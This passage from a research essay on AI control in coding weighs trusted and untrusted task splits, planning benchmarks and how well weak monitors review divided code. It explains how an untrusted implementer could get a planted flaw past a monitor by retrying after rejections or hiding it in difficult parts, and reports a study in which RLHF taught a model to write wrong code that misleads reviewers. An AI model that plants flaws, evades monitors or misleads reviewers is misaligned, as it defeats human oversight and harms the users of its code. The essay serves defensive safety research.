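| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash / GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.14 | 65.71 | 64.95 | 72.95 |
| Qwen3.5-27B / Qwen3.8-27B | 46.86 | 58.29 | 50.86 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B / Qwen3-4B | 18.86 | 24.57 | 23.43 | 19.62 |

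The trusted split scores lower than the stronger model alone, by 5.71 points in the first row and 7.43 in the third. But a developer who won't let an untrusted model work alone would otherwise have to use the weaker model for everything, and the trusted split scores 6.29 and 4.00 points higher than the weaker model alone. It keeps about half of the gain from using GPT-5.6-Sol instead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about a third of the gain from using Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3.5-27B.

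The untrusted split does better in both rows with GPT-5.6-Sol, by 12 points in the first. The trusted split does better in the last row, because Gemma-3-4B wrote such poor code that a better plan hardly helped. On Code2Bench, though, the same two small models did better when the stronger one planned (22.43 against 18.59).

These differences are less precise than the decimals make them look. One LiveCodeBench problem is worth 0.57 points, and a score near 60 on 175 problems has a standard error of almost 4 points. All the conditions used the same problems, which makes the comparisons somewhat more reliable, but a gap of 5.71 points is still only ten problems.

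On Code2Bench, the larger models lost little or nothing by using a weaker model's plans instead of working alone. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 36.87 alone and 36.56 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans, while Qwen3.8-27B rose slightly from 34.56 to 35.02 with Qwen3.5-27B's. Perhaps a task that already states its constraints leaves a planner less to get wrong. The gap between models was also small, with GPT-5.6-Sol and the two DeepSeek models scoring within half a point of each other alone. GPT-5.6-Sol did best with its own plans, scoring 41.17, which is 4.6 points higher than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

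Some of the loss on LiveCodeBench may not come from the planner's weakness. With no weaker model involved, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.14 when it wrote code directly and 56.57 when it first wrote a plan and then followed it. The planning prompt may explain the drop, because it forbade deliberation and any mention of discarded approaches, whereas a model that answered directly could work through the problem in text before its final block of code. If so, a developer could recover part of the loss by letting the trusted planner think before it writes the plan.

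A model can also plan better than it codes. Working alone, Qwen3-8B solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than Ministral-3-8B, a Mistral model of the same size (24.57 against 29.14). But both models did better with Qwen3-8B's plans than with Ministral's. Wang and colleagues describe a problem about the smallest and largest elements of many subsequences, which neither model could solve directly. Qwen3-8B planned to sort the array and count how often each element would be the minimum or the maximum. It failed to turn this plan into working code, but Ministral succeeded.

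So a developer with several trusted models should test them as planners rather than assume that the best coder will plan best. The test needn't involve the untrusted model. In nine of ten groups of models, the same planner was best for every coder in the group, which suggests that a ranking made with one coder will often hold for another.

### Stronger plans for weaker coders

With GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 24.57 to 50.10, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 46.86 to 68.00, slightly above what GPT-5.6-Sol scored with its own plans. On this evidence, having the untrusted model split the task for a moderately strong trusted model might lose no work, apart from anything the monitor rejects.

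A good plan seems to help less when the coder is below some level of ability, perhaps because a very weak coder can't use a sophisticated plan. Gemma-3-4B's score rose only from 18.86 to 26.10 with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. It did a little better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans (28.00), though GPT-5.6-Sol was the better planner for almost every other coder. The coder's weakness matters less on function-level tasks. On Code2Bench, Ministral-3-14B scored 39.78 with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans, within 1.4 points of GPT-5.6-Sol's score when it both planned and coded.

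GPT-5.6-Sol's plans added about 18 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score but only about 1 to its own. This is hard to explain, and Wang and colleagues don't give a reason. If something in the set-up hurt GPT-5.6-Sol's coding, it would also have lowered the trusted split's scores in the first two rows of the table, so the real gap between the arrangements would be smaller than it looks.

There is similar evidence from the specialised field of writing small, fast programs for graphics chips. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that weaker models consistently succeeded more often with a strong model's plans than with their own. The gains were larger when both models came from the same family, which would suit a developer whose trusted model is a smaller model from the same family as the untrusted one.

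The developer can also improve the trusted implementer separately. Wang and colleagues trained three small coders on a million ordinary programming examples that contained no plans. The training helped two of them on both benchmarks and with almost every planner. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score rose from 14.29 to 20.00 working alone and from 34.48 to 37.33 with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans. They didn't train any planners, so their study can't show how far training one would reduce the loss in a trusted split.

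### Limits of the planning results

Since the coders also saw the whole problem, a strong coder given a poor plan could work out what the plan had missed. An implementer that sees only its own part can't do this, so a strict trusted split probably loses more than 6 or 7 points. The untrusted split would also do worse if the trusted implementer saw only one part at a time, but the developer has no safety reason to hide the rest from a trusted model.

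In this study too, one planner described one short program and one coder wrote all of it, so nobody split the task. Planning a payment system with four parts also requires deciding what each part passes to the next, and a weak model might be much worse at that than at outlining a contest solution.

The gaps in strength between planner and coder were mostly modest. Wang and colleagues gave plans from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters to coders from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Ministral-3 families, and the largest coder had 32 billion. They report no result for such a planner with GPT-5.6-Sol or a DeepSeek model as the coder. A developer who trusts a model only because it is weak might have to use a planner that much weaker than the coder. With thinking modes on, the loss could shrink or grow, since a strong coder that reasons at length might notice a bad plan, or its performance might drop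 further if it follows one.

None of the models was trying to cause harm. GPT-5.6-Sol presumably wrote the best plans it could, so the untrusted split's scores show how much an honest planner adds. A hostile planner could score just as high on most tasks and cause harm on only a few, which would barely change usefulness.

### How errors multiply across parts

Suppose a decomposer cuts a task into five parts, and the implementer gets each part right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole program is right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten parts, that probability falls to about 60%. To get a five-part program right 95% of the time, the implementer must get each part right about 99% of the time.

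Assuming that errors are independent gives 77% correct programs, which is close to the worst case. If no program has more than one error, the five 5% error rates add up to 25%, and 75% of programs are correct. If the errors always occur together, 95% are correct. Copies of one model often misunderstand the same things, so the true figure is probably somewhat above 77%.

But a model that writes the whole program in one go also has to get all five pieces right, so multiplying the odds isn't by itself a reason against dividing the task. Dividing it adds two chances to fail, one when the decomposer splits the task and one when someone combines the pieces. It also removes context that might have helped with each piece, but it lets a tester check the pieces one at a time. If tests caught every faulty piece and the implementer could retry it once with the same odds of success, each piece would be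 right 99.75% of the time and the whole program nearly 99% of the time.

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, put this into a formula. In simplified notation, the chance that a divided task comes out right is

*d* × *m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where *d* is the chance of a correct division, *m* the chance of a correct merge, and each *p* the chance of solving one part. If *u* is the chance of solving the task undivided, division can only pay if *d* × *m* is greater than *u* and every *p* is greater than *u*. The proof is short: every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the product can't be greater than any factor or any group of factors.

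Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that dividing the task helps. If a decomposer divides correctly 80% of the time, the merge works 95% of the time, and each of five parts succeeds 95% of the time, multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 59%. A model that could solve 60% of such tasks undivided would meet both conditions and still do slightly better without the division. On harder tasks, where it could solve only 40% undivided, division would be a large improvement.

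In a trusted split, *d* depends on the weak model. If a bad division always spoils the result, a decomposer that divides 70% of tasks correctly limits usefulness to 70%, however good the implementer is. But if the task isn't split, the developer would accept only the trusted model working alone, and its *u* on hard tasks may be close to zero, which a mediocre decomposer can easily improve on.

### When dividing a task loses work

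Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, found a case where dividing the task was nearly disastrous. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop, used to prove that a program works. For a loop that adds up invoices, the invariant might be that the running total equals the sum of the invoices read so far. It must meet three conditions: it holds when the loop starts, each pass preserves it, and it guarantees the required result at the end.

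GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found a valid invariant for 49% of 210 problems when it got the whole problem, some general instructions and fifty attempts. Akhond and colleagues then split the task by the three conditions for a valid invariant. For each condition, the model made ten attempts at a statement that met it. They then showed the model all thirty statements, noting which had passed, and gave it fifty attempts to combine them, but it succeeded on at most 8% of the problems.

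GPT-4o had the most trouble with the middle condition, which it met for only 15% of the problems, compared with 45% for the starting condition and 40% for the final one. It met all three for 26 problems, or 12%. The figure would have been under 3% if success on each condition were independent of the others, but easy problems tended to be easy in every part. GPT-4o solved only 15 of those 26 problems when it had to combine its answers.

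Missing context may explain part of the loss. With ten attempts, GPT-4o solved 27% of the whole problems with instructions and 19% without, but only 15% when it had to meet just the middle condition, even though a complete invariant meets all three conditions. This isn't a clean test because the prompts weren't identical, but the single-condition prompts left out everything unrelated to that condition, much as a specification for an isolated implementer would.

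The task was also divided poorly, because each of the three parts has a trivial answer. A statement that is always true, such as "*x* equals *x*", holds at the start and survives every pass, and the required result guarantees itself. Correct answers to the three parts may therefore not combine into a correct invariant. The model also combined candidates badly when a correct invariant was among them. Akhond and colleagues checked this informally on ten problems, and none of the model's fifty attempts at each problem matched the correct invariant. Showing GPT-4o worked examples of similar problems helped far more than dividing the task did, and raised success to 76%.

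The loss can be large in ordinary programming too. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each write half the methods of a class (a bundle of functions that share data). Even with full written specifications, the merged code passed 58.2% of the tests, while code from one copy that wrote the whole class passed 88.6%. When the specifications contained only the names and inputs of the methods, the pass rates fell to 24.6% for the merged code and 55.8% for the single copy.

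Chacón Sartori designed the experiment to provoke conflicts, so these losses are probably higher than a developer should expect. He told one copy to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, hid the code that sets up the shared data, and assigned the methods alternately, whether or not they belonged together. He attributed about 16 percentage points of the gap to the difficulty of coordinating and 11 to the hidden information. A third copy that received both halves and the full specification brought the pass rate back to 88.9%, but it saw the whole class. In a trusted split, the developer would have to give that repair either to a trusted model, which may be too weak for it, or to an untrusted one, which would then no longer be isolated.

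### When dividing a task gains work

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues had more success with much simpler tasks. They had Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, divide problems, solve the parts and merge the answers, and compared this with step-by-step reasoning that used a similar amount of computing power. One task was to pick out a certain letter from every word in a list and join the letters. Dividing the problem began to work better than step-by-step reasoning at between 20 and 50 words when the prompt contained examples of the same task, and at between 10 and 20 words when it contained only general examples. In a second task, the model had to replace each word with its length and reverse the list, so one step depended on another. Dividing that task worked better from about 7 words.

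The workers in this experiment saw neither the original problem nor the other parts, as in the strict trusted split. Isolating workers apparently doesn't have to ruin the result when each part is self-contained. But splitting a list of 50 words into shorter lists takes little skill, and few programs divide so easily into self-contained parts.

The model that did the merging saw the original problem again and could correct mistakes. Sometimes a part had arrived without its data, and the model ignored the split and solved the problem directly. This works only if the merging model can solve the task itself, which the trusted model usually can't.

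Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) achieved gains on whole software projects in *When Parallelism Pays Off*. They had a model write a blueprint that lists each file, the names it defines and the other files it uses. An ordinary graph algorithm then grouped files that depend heavily on each other, and each group went to one coding agent. The method tries to minimise *W* + *αC*, where *W* is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must be done in order, *C* is the total strength of the dependencies between groups, and *α* is the weight given to *C*. Smaller groups let more agents work at once but create more dependencies between groups.

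On ten small projects, the share of tests passed rose from 56.8% with a single agent to 68.1%, and the work took less time and money. On 18 larger projects, the reported increase was 14.0%. Dividing the work was not enough by itself to produce these gains. Claude Code with Agent Teams, a commercial tool that also runs several agents in parallel, finished fastest on both sets, but its code was worse than the single agent's.

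This result is encouraging for the trusted split because an algorithm has no motives. A weak decomposer could let the algorithm choose the cuts and concentrate on the blueprint. It would still have to decide what files a new project needs, which may be the harder part. The agents also built on one another's finished files, and a lead agent sent failed tests back for repair, so the result isn't evidence of what isolated workers could do. A developer who wanted isolation would probably set *α* high, since a specification has to describe every dependency that crosses a boundary.

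A weak model may be better suited to choosing what the implementer sees. *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation* (2025) cites an earlier finding that weak models locate the relevant code in a project about as well as strong ones. One method it tests relies on this by having the weak model remove irrelevant code before the strong model starts. In a trusted split, the same step would also limit what the untrusted model can read.

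Dividing a task seems to help weak workers more than strong ones. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into programs made of small questions for a model to answer, and the gain over asking about the whole policy at once grew as the answering model got weaker. Once the questions were small enough, it mattered much less which model answered them. If programming works the same way, division helps most in the untrusted split, where the weak model writes the code. In the trusted split, the strong implementer may have been able to do the whole task without help, and the developer accepts the drawbacks of dividing it mainly to gain safety. It then matters a great deal whether short parts make faults easier for a weak reviewer to find and repair.

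### Who plans in current coding systems

Most coding systems with several agents already separate planning from coding, though not for reasons of trust. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software built around coding models, describes systems that resemble a software company. MetaGPT has an architect and a project manager who divide the work, and an engineer who writes the code. In PairCoder, a "navigator" proposes and selects plans and a "driver" implements them. SoA creates new agents as it runs, depending on how complex each function looks.

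Nearly all of these systems also have an agent that criticises the code and sends it back for repair. In AgentCoder, one agent writes tests independently of the code, so that a mistake in the code doesn't carry over into the tests. A plain script then runs them.

The job titles can mislead because such systems often use the same model for every role, as Wang and colleagues note. If that model is untrusted, splitting the work among the roles does little to establish that the result is safe. Research that does mix models often aims to save money, and for that purpose Wang and colleagues recommend a large model for planning and a much smaller one for coding. If the small model is trusted but the large one is not, this is an untrusted split without a monitor, and a company could adopt it just to save money.

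A trusted split would need a bigger change. Fu and colleagues describe agents that coordinate through shared files, tests and logs. *CooperBench* (2026) tested coding agents as teammates and found that the successful ones agreed on who would do what and negotiated when their approaches clashed. Isolated implementers can't negotiate, so the weak decomposer would have to divide the work and resolve any clashes in the specifications beforehand. Experiments so far have tested weaker planning and isolated workers separately, and the losses from the two could well make each other worse.

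## Whether dividing code helps a weaker reviewer

A developer who has the trusted model split the task accepts that less work will get finished, partly in the hope that a weak monitor will find short parts easier to review. There is good evidence that people repair a faulty program much better once it has been divided well. It is less clear that division helps a reviewer notice the fault, and nearly all the evidence comes from code whose author wasn't trying to hide anything.

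### Repairing programs in pieces

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 30 programmers spend 177 hours repairing programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Eleven were experts, including six olympiad medallists. The other 19 could solve medium problems on LeetCode, a practice site, but rarely hard ones. The test set was 30 problems that GPT-4's programs had failed to solve.

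The programmers got each program in one of four forms. The first was GPT-4's original, and in the second a fixed rule had moved every loop and if-statement into its own function. GPT-4 produced the other two by dividing the original into functions with descriptions, once with only a few basic examples and once with lessons from earlier repairs. To get those lessons, Wen and colleagues had people repair differently divided versions of the same program and say how the division had helped or hindered them. They then gave GPT-4 five contrasting pairs as examples and prompted it to criticise a division, improve it, and choose the best of several candidates. A divided version counted only if it gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so the same mistakes appeared in every version of a program.

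Non-experts fully repaired the original program for 9 of the 30 problems (30.0%) and the program divided with the lessons for 19 (63.3%). For experts, the share rose from 56.7% to 90%. Non-experts with these divided programs therefore did about as well as experts with the originals. They also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed. Nearly all of the gain came on hard problems.

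To compare divisions, Wen and colleagues defined a division's *assistive value* as

*η* = ∫₀ᵀ *s*(*t*) d*t*

where *s*(*t*) is the share of tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for time *t*, and *T* is the total time. This is the area under the curve of the program's score, so it rewards both a better repair and an earlier one. Suppose a program starts out passing 40% of its tests and the programmer has an hour. If the programmer fixes it completely after 12 minutes, the assistive value is 12 × 0.4 + 48 × 1, or 52.8 out of a possible 60. If the fix takes 40 minutes, the value is 36, and if it never comes, 24.

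Good divisions often put special cases in their own functions. In a puzzle about piles, two short functions each checked for one special case, and programmers quickly noticed that a third was missing. Dividing a calculation also creates intermediate results that a reviewer can inspect. In a user study of AI-written analysis code, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), some code was hard to check because it went straight to the final result, and one participant added a step just to have something to verify by hand.

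Unlike these programmers, a monitor has to decide whether there is a fault at all, usually without a complete set of tests. The programmers knew that something was wrong because they were asked to debug the program, and they could submit each attempt to see how it scored. Assistive value measures how quickly someone can repair a program with the help of a complete set of tests, so a division could score well on it without making an unsuspected fault easier to see.

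### Judging programs without repairing them

Wen and colleagues also tested models as judges, which is closer to monitoring. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's programs for APPS, a set of competition problems, its accuracy was 6.1% on the original programs and 22.4% on the well-divided ones. GPT-4's accuracy in judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9%. GPT-3.5 therefore judged the well-divided programs more accurately than GPT-4 judged the originals.

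These accuracies are well below the 50% that random guessing would score on a yes-or-no question, probably because they measure only the share of wrong programs that the judge recognised as wrong. GPT-4 had solved 22 of the 120 APPS problems, which leaves 98 wrong programs, and 6.1% and 22.4% match 6 and 22 out of 98. If so, GPT-3.5 still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong programs after division. A judge that became more likely to reject every program, including correct ones, would also have improved on this score, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much correct code the monitor would reject.

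The model couldn't always fix the faults it found. When GPT-4 tried to repair its own APPS programs, the share that were fully correct rose only from 18.3% to 21.7%, even with the best way of dividing the code.

### Who can tell which division will help

The fixed rule produced the most and simplest functions, but it didn't help the programmers much. On APPS it made 4.5 functions per program on average, compared with 3.1 for the learned method. A developer therefore can't make code reviewable just by limiting the length of each part, because someone has to choose where to divide it.

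People were bad at recognising helpful divisions of code. Wen and colleagues showed annotators pairs of divisions and asked which would help a programmer more, without letting them attempt the repair. The majority view of three annotators matched the measured assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 matched it 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 54.3% without examples and 62.5% with them.

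This favours having the strong model divide the task if that model is trying to help, as GPT-4 was in the study. GPT-4 was better at predicting what would help a human reviewer. A person who divides the task by intuition may choose divisions that look tidy but don't help, and a weak trusted model may do only slightly better. But an untrusted model could use the same predictive skill to make the review harder by picking the less helpful of two divisions, and people who saw both probably wouldn't notice.

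A trusted decomposer can learn some of this skill. Wen and colleagues trained Code-LLaMA-13B, a small open model, on GPT-4's divisions. Their ranking model estimated that its divisions were then more helpful than those GPT-4 made with only basic examples. A developer who distrusts the strong model might not want to train on its divisions, since the small model could learn to make unhelpful ones too. The repair records are a safer source of training data, and the study used only five pairs of them. The developer should also measure how well reviewers do with a division rather than ask which one they prefer.

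GPT-4 divided programs that were already finished, whereas the trusted split divides the task before any code is written. A developer could instead let the untrusted model write the whole program and then have a trusted model reorganise it for the monitor. This avoids the loss from isolated workers, though the untrusted model would know what the whole program was for. Even fairly weak models can reorganise a program. Code-LLaMA-13B's divided versions matched the original program's outputs 92.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for GPT-4's.

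The two versions may give the same outputs on the tests but still differ on other inputs. If the monitor reads the reorganised version and the company runs the original, the original could contain a flaw, triggered only by a rare invoice, that is missing from the code the monitor approved. The company should therefore run the version the monitor read.

### Shorter parts and missing context

A weak reviewer may miss faults because the code is long. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on 794 files with known security holes. The models were less likely to find a hole in a larger file or near a file's end. Splitting the files into blocks without regard to what the code did raised the share of holes found by an average of 37% in relative terms. For one common type of hole, GPT-3.5 found 37.6% after the split, up from 19.2%.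 The smaller models generally gained most. The average is somewhat inflated because it uses the best block size for each model and type of hole.

False alarms rose too, mostly because the blocks had lost their context. A database query built from a user's input looks dangerous if the code that cleans the input is in another block. A subtask specification could prevent these false alarms by stating that the input has already been cleaned. But the monitor then has to rely on another part to clean it, and if no part does, reviewing the parts separately may not reveal the problem.

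Giving the reviewer all the available context doesn't reliably help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models' reviews of 350 proposed code changes with human reviewers' comments. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found 15% to 31% of the issues people had flagged. All eight did better with a short prompt containing the changes and a summary than with a slightly longer one that added details such as how the code runs and what the tests look like. This suggests that a reviewer needs a compact statement of what matters elsewhere in the program, which is roughly what a good specification provides. Kumar used another model to decide whether an issue had been found, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

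Human reviewers seem to benefit in a different way, by reporting fewer false defects. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a Pac-Man-style game, with three defects added on purpose. Half of them got one combined change, and half got the same code as two separate changes, each with its own purpose. The group with the combined change wrongly reported six defects, and the group with separate changes wrongly reported one. The combined-change group found 20 real defects and the other group found 17, out of a possible 42 each, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups took about the same time.

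This result is less encouraging than the repair experiment's, but the test was also weaker. It divided a small change only once, and with 14 people in each group it could have missed a moderate benefit. It does show that cleaner divisions can reduce false alarms without helping reviewers find more faults.

### Function-by-function review with written specifications

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, describe a system closer to a monitor that checks code against specifications. The system, NLForge, looks for memory errors in C programs, such as using memory after the program has released it. Starting with the functions that call no others, a model summarizes what each function does to memory and what its callers must guarantee, for instance that a certain pointer "must not have been previously freed". The system then moves up to the functions that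 call these, and gives the model the summaries in place of the code they describe. Finally, the model checks each function on the assumption that its callers meet the requirements in its summary.

Li and Song compared this with giving the same model the whole program at once. The programs came from a verification competition, so the researchers knew which were faulty. In the table, the first number is the count for whole-program review and the second is the count for function-by-function review. The last column totals the three groups.

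| Model and type of error | Synthetic tests | Data structures | Control flow | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, false alarms | 153 → 96 | 110 → 206 | 4 → 5 | 267 → 307 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed faults | 0 → 0 | 13 → 6 | 5 → 0 | 18 → 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, false alarms | 63 → 137 | 42 → 139 | 1 → 1 | 106 → 277 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, missed faults | 44 → 31 | 130 → 57 | 44 → 9 | 218 → 97 |
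| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, false alarms | 307 → 183 | 176 → 177 | 7 → 4 | 490 → 364 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, missed faults | 4 → 25 | 26 → 65 | 35 → 23 | 65 → 113 |

On the synthetic tests, which are short and built from templates, false alarms fell for Sonnet and Gemini and more than doubled for Qwen. Over all the programs, Sonnet and Qwen missed fewer faults but raised more false alarms, while Gemini did the reverse. If both kinds of error count equally, Sonnet and Qwen made slightly more errors than with undivided review, and Gemini made fewer. Dividing the review seems to have changed how readily each model raised an alarm more than it helped the models tell faulty programs from safe ones.

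The control-flow group is an exception. Many of its programs come from real software, and they are more complex than the others. With division, Qwen's missed faults in this group fell from 44 to 9 with no additional false alarms, and Gemini made fewer errors of both kinds. This is the study's best evidence that division helps a weaker reviewer when a program is too complicated to follow as a whole. The group has only about 108 programs, and just 23 of them are safe, so the false-alarm counts are especially rough. Li and Song describe all their results as preliminary.

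Dividing the code didn't help every weak model, since Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, missed more faults overall. Li and Song think smaller models benefit only if their summaries are reliable, because a mistake in one summary can mislead the review of every function that depends on it. In a trusted split, the monitor wouldn't make mistakes working out each specification from the code, because a weak model would have written the specifications in advance. But those specifications may be wrong too.

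Memory safety is also easier to check than most properties, because it means the same thing in every program. Memory-safe code can still do the wrong thing, such as paying the wrong supplier. A developer may not need a model to monitor properties this well defined. CPAchecker, a conventional verification tool, gave no wrong answers on the 2,786 tasks in Li and Song's main comparison, though it left 247 undecided.

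### False alarms over many small reviews

Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 2% of sound parts. If a sound program has ten parts and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. With twenty parts, it is about 33%. To keep the rate for a ten-part program down to 5%, the monitor could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of sound parts. False alarms probably cluster, as coding errors do, so the true figure for ten parts is likely to be below 18%.

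That may be no worse than reviewing the whole program at once. The models that Li and Song tested raised false alarms on 8% to 37% of safe programs when they reviewed each program whole. A false alarm on one part also wastes less work, since the developer can keep the other parts.

The alarms still take up somebody's time. If a company runs 200 ten-part programs through this monitor, it can expect about 40 false alarms. Suppose six of the programs contain a planted flaw, each in a single part, and the monitor catches four of them. Only one alarm in eleven is real, and the person who handles the alarms may soon start to dismiss them. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then catch fewer flaws. Each of the ten reviews adds to the chance of a false alarm, but only the one that covers the flawed part can catch the flaw.

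The developer's response to an alarm also matters. The easiest response is to ask the untrusted implementer to rewrite the part. If the monitor catches a planted flaw two times in three, an implementer with one attempt gets it through a third of the time. If it can retry after each rejection, up to three attempts in total, it succeeds about 70% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. It would be safer to have the trusted model write any rejected part and to treat repeated alarms as evidence about the implementer.

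### Honest mistakes and planted flaws

None of these experiments used faults chosen to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their repair experiment didn't test subtle, misleading errors of the kind people tend to overlook, and they leave open whether dividing the code would help with those.

Some of the same researchers then showed that ordinary training can produce errors like that. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) started from a common method that trains a model to write answers people approve of. For programming, they rewarded a small model whenever its code passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because their reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before the training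 and 47.9% of those written after it, although the model had barely improved at solving the problems.

The wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some passed every test that a reviewer wrote. The training had reduced the kind of structure that had helped programmers repair code, although nobody had asked for that. A trusted decomposer can partly prevent this by requiring certain functions, but it doesn't control the code inside them. If the developer trained the implementer on the monitor's approval of each part, the implementer could learn which faults the monitor overlooks.

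A reviewer's success with one kind of fault is also a poor guide to its success with another. In the same study, a detector did little better than guessing on these programs, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code on cue.

Dividing a task may not help people detect deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model divide questions, rather than code, into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This raised human accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions about knowledge, facts and long texts, but brought no gain on three sets that involved detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the division broke up what a conversation was about, which didn't help anyone judge whether the speaker was being deceptive. The deception sets contributed only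 about thirty questions, so this is weak evidence, but the explanation would apply to code too. Dividing the payment program into reading, filtering, adding and writing helps a monitor check each job, but it doesn't direct the monitor's attention to where a dishonest implementer would hide something.

Where an implementer plants its flaws can make a large difference. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the faults in nine simple parts of a program but only 30% of those in a tenth, difficult part. It would catch 84% of honest mistakes spread evenly over the parts, but only 30% of flaws planted in the difficult part. An experiment that measures only honest mistakes can therefore greatly overestimate how many planted flaws the monitor would catch, even if the monitor and the division of the code are the same.

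If a division doesn't help reviewers with ordinary bugs in honest experiments, it is unlikely to help them with better-hidden ones, and isolating the implementers would be the main remaining safety reason to use it. In the repair experiment, well-chosen divisions of hard problems did help. This finding applies better to a trusted split, where the division is also honest, than to an untrusted split, where the division may be dishonest and the monitor reviews instructions before there is any code. *Factor(T,U)* reports that a trusted split strengthened a weak monitor even when the implementer was trying to hide a flaw.

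## How every part can be right and the program wrong

MITRE's *CWE-435*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, covers components that behave correctly alone but misbehave when combined. In one of its examples, programmers moved code from Unix, where capitalization in file names matters, to Windows, where it doesn't. One part of the system still treated .jsp and .JSP as different file types, which made sense on Unix, and served .JSP files as plain text, which could expose the program's source code.

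MITRE uses the term only when every component follows its specification. If one doesn't, the fault belongs in another class, though MITRE acknowledges that this distinction blurs in practice, for instance when everyone ignores the official standard. MITRE also describes these weaknesses as under-studied. Boundary flaws are faults of this kind in a program that a decomposer has divided.

### When correct parts make a correct program

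Let *S* be what the user asked for, *S*₁ to *S*ₙ the subtask specifications, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ the pieces of code. A short script *C* runs the pieces and passes results between them. The specifications fit together if this holds for every possible choice of code:

if *P*₁ meets *S*₁, …, and *P*ₙ meets *S*ₙ, then *C*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) meets *S*.

For a fixed script, logicians would write this as *S*₁ ∧ … ∧ *S*ₙ ⇒ *S*, meaning the specifications together imply the request.

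A program with a boundary flaw can work at first and break later. If someone replaces one part with a faster version that also meets that part's specification, the program can break even though nobody has made a coding error.

Reviewing parts one at a time can't show that the specifications imply the request, and checking this directly would mean thinking about all the specifications at once. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* breaks the job into smaller checks, by treating what each part must deliver as a guarantee that holds whenever the part's assumptions do. For parts that run in a chain, someone then checks that

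1. the user's input satisfies the first part's assumption,
2. what the earlier parts guarantee covers what each later part assumes, and
3. all the guarantees together give the user what they asked for.

A chain of four parts needs five such checks: one at the start, three where the parts meet, and one at the end. None of them involves reading code. If two parts call each other, the argument needs more care because each guarantee may depend on the other, which can make the reasoning circular.

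### An invoice paid twice

The specifications for the payment program might look like this:

| Part | May assume | Must deliver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the file | The file has the agreed format | One record for every row, with supplier, amount and status |
| Drop cancelled invoices | Every record has a status | Every record that isn't cancelled, unchanged |
| Add up | No cancelled invoices, and no invoice listed twice | The sum of the amounts for each supplier |
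| Write the payment file | One total per supplier | One line per supplier, for that total |

Suppose someone in accounts enters the same invoice for 120 on two rows. The reader returns two records, as it must. Neither is cancelled, so the second part keeps both. The adding-up part computes 240, and the last part writes a payment for 240, although the company owes only 120.

Every part passes its own tests. The reader's tests check that the number of records matches the number of rows. The adder's tests use lists in which each invoice appears once, because its specification allows that assumption.

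The split fails at the joint before the adder:

(one record for every row) ∧ (every uncancelled record kept) ⇏ (no invoice listed twice)

The adder's assumption would hold if the file never repeated an invoice, but nobody guaranteed that. When the assumption fails, the specification doesn't define what the adder should do, so the adder could return 240, return zero or stop with an error and still meet it.

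The adder couldn't have fixed the problem anyway. Its records have no invoice numbers, so it can't distinguish a repeated invoice from two separate deliveries at the same price. The reader has the invoice numbers and could drop the second row, but its specification requires a record for every row, and a strict monitor would be right to reject a reader that left one out. The decomposer therefore has to change the specification. It also has to decide what counts as a repeat, since two suppliers may both have an invoice numbered 1041, and what to do if two rows have the same number but different amounts, which is probably a question for someone in accounts.

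A test of the whole program easily finds the flaw. The tester makes a file that lists one invoice for 120 on two rows and expects a payment of 120, but the program writes 240 and fails the test. The test doesn't show which specification is at fault. To find out, the developer could keep the invoice number in each record and, before the adder, insert a line of ordinary code that stops the program if a number appears twice for one supplier. This line is also useful after release, because an interrupted payment run usually costs less than a wrong payment.

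### What can be wrong with the specifications

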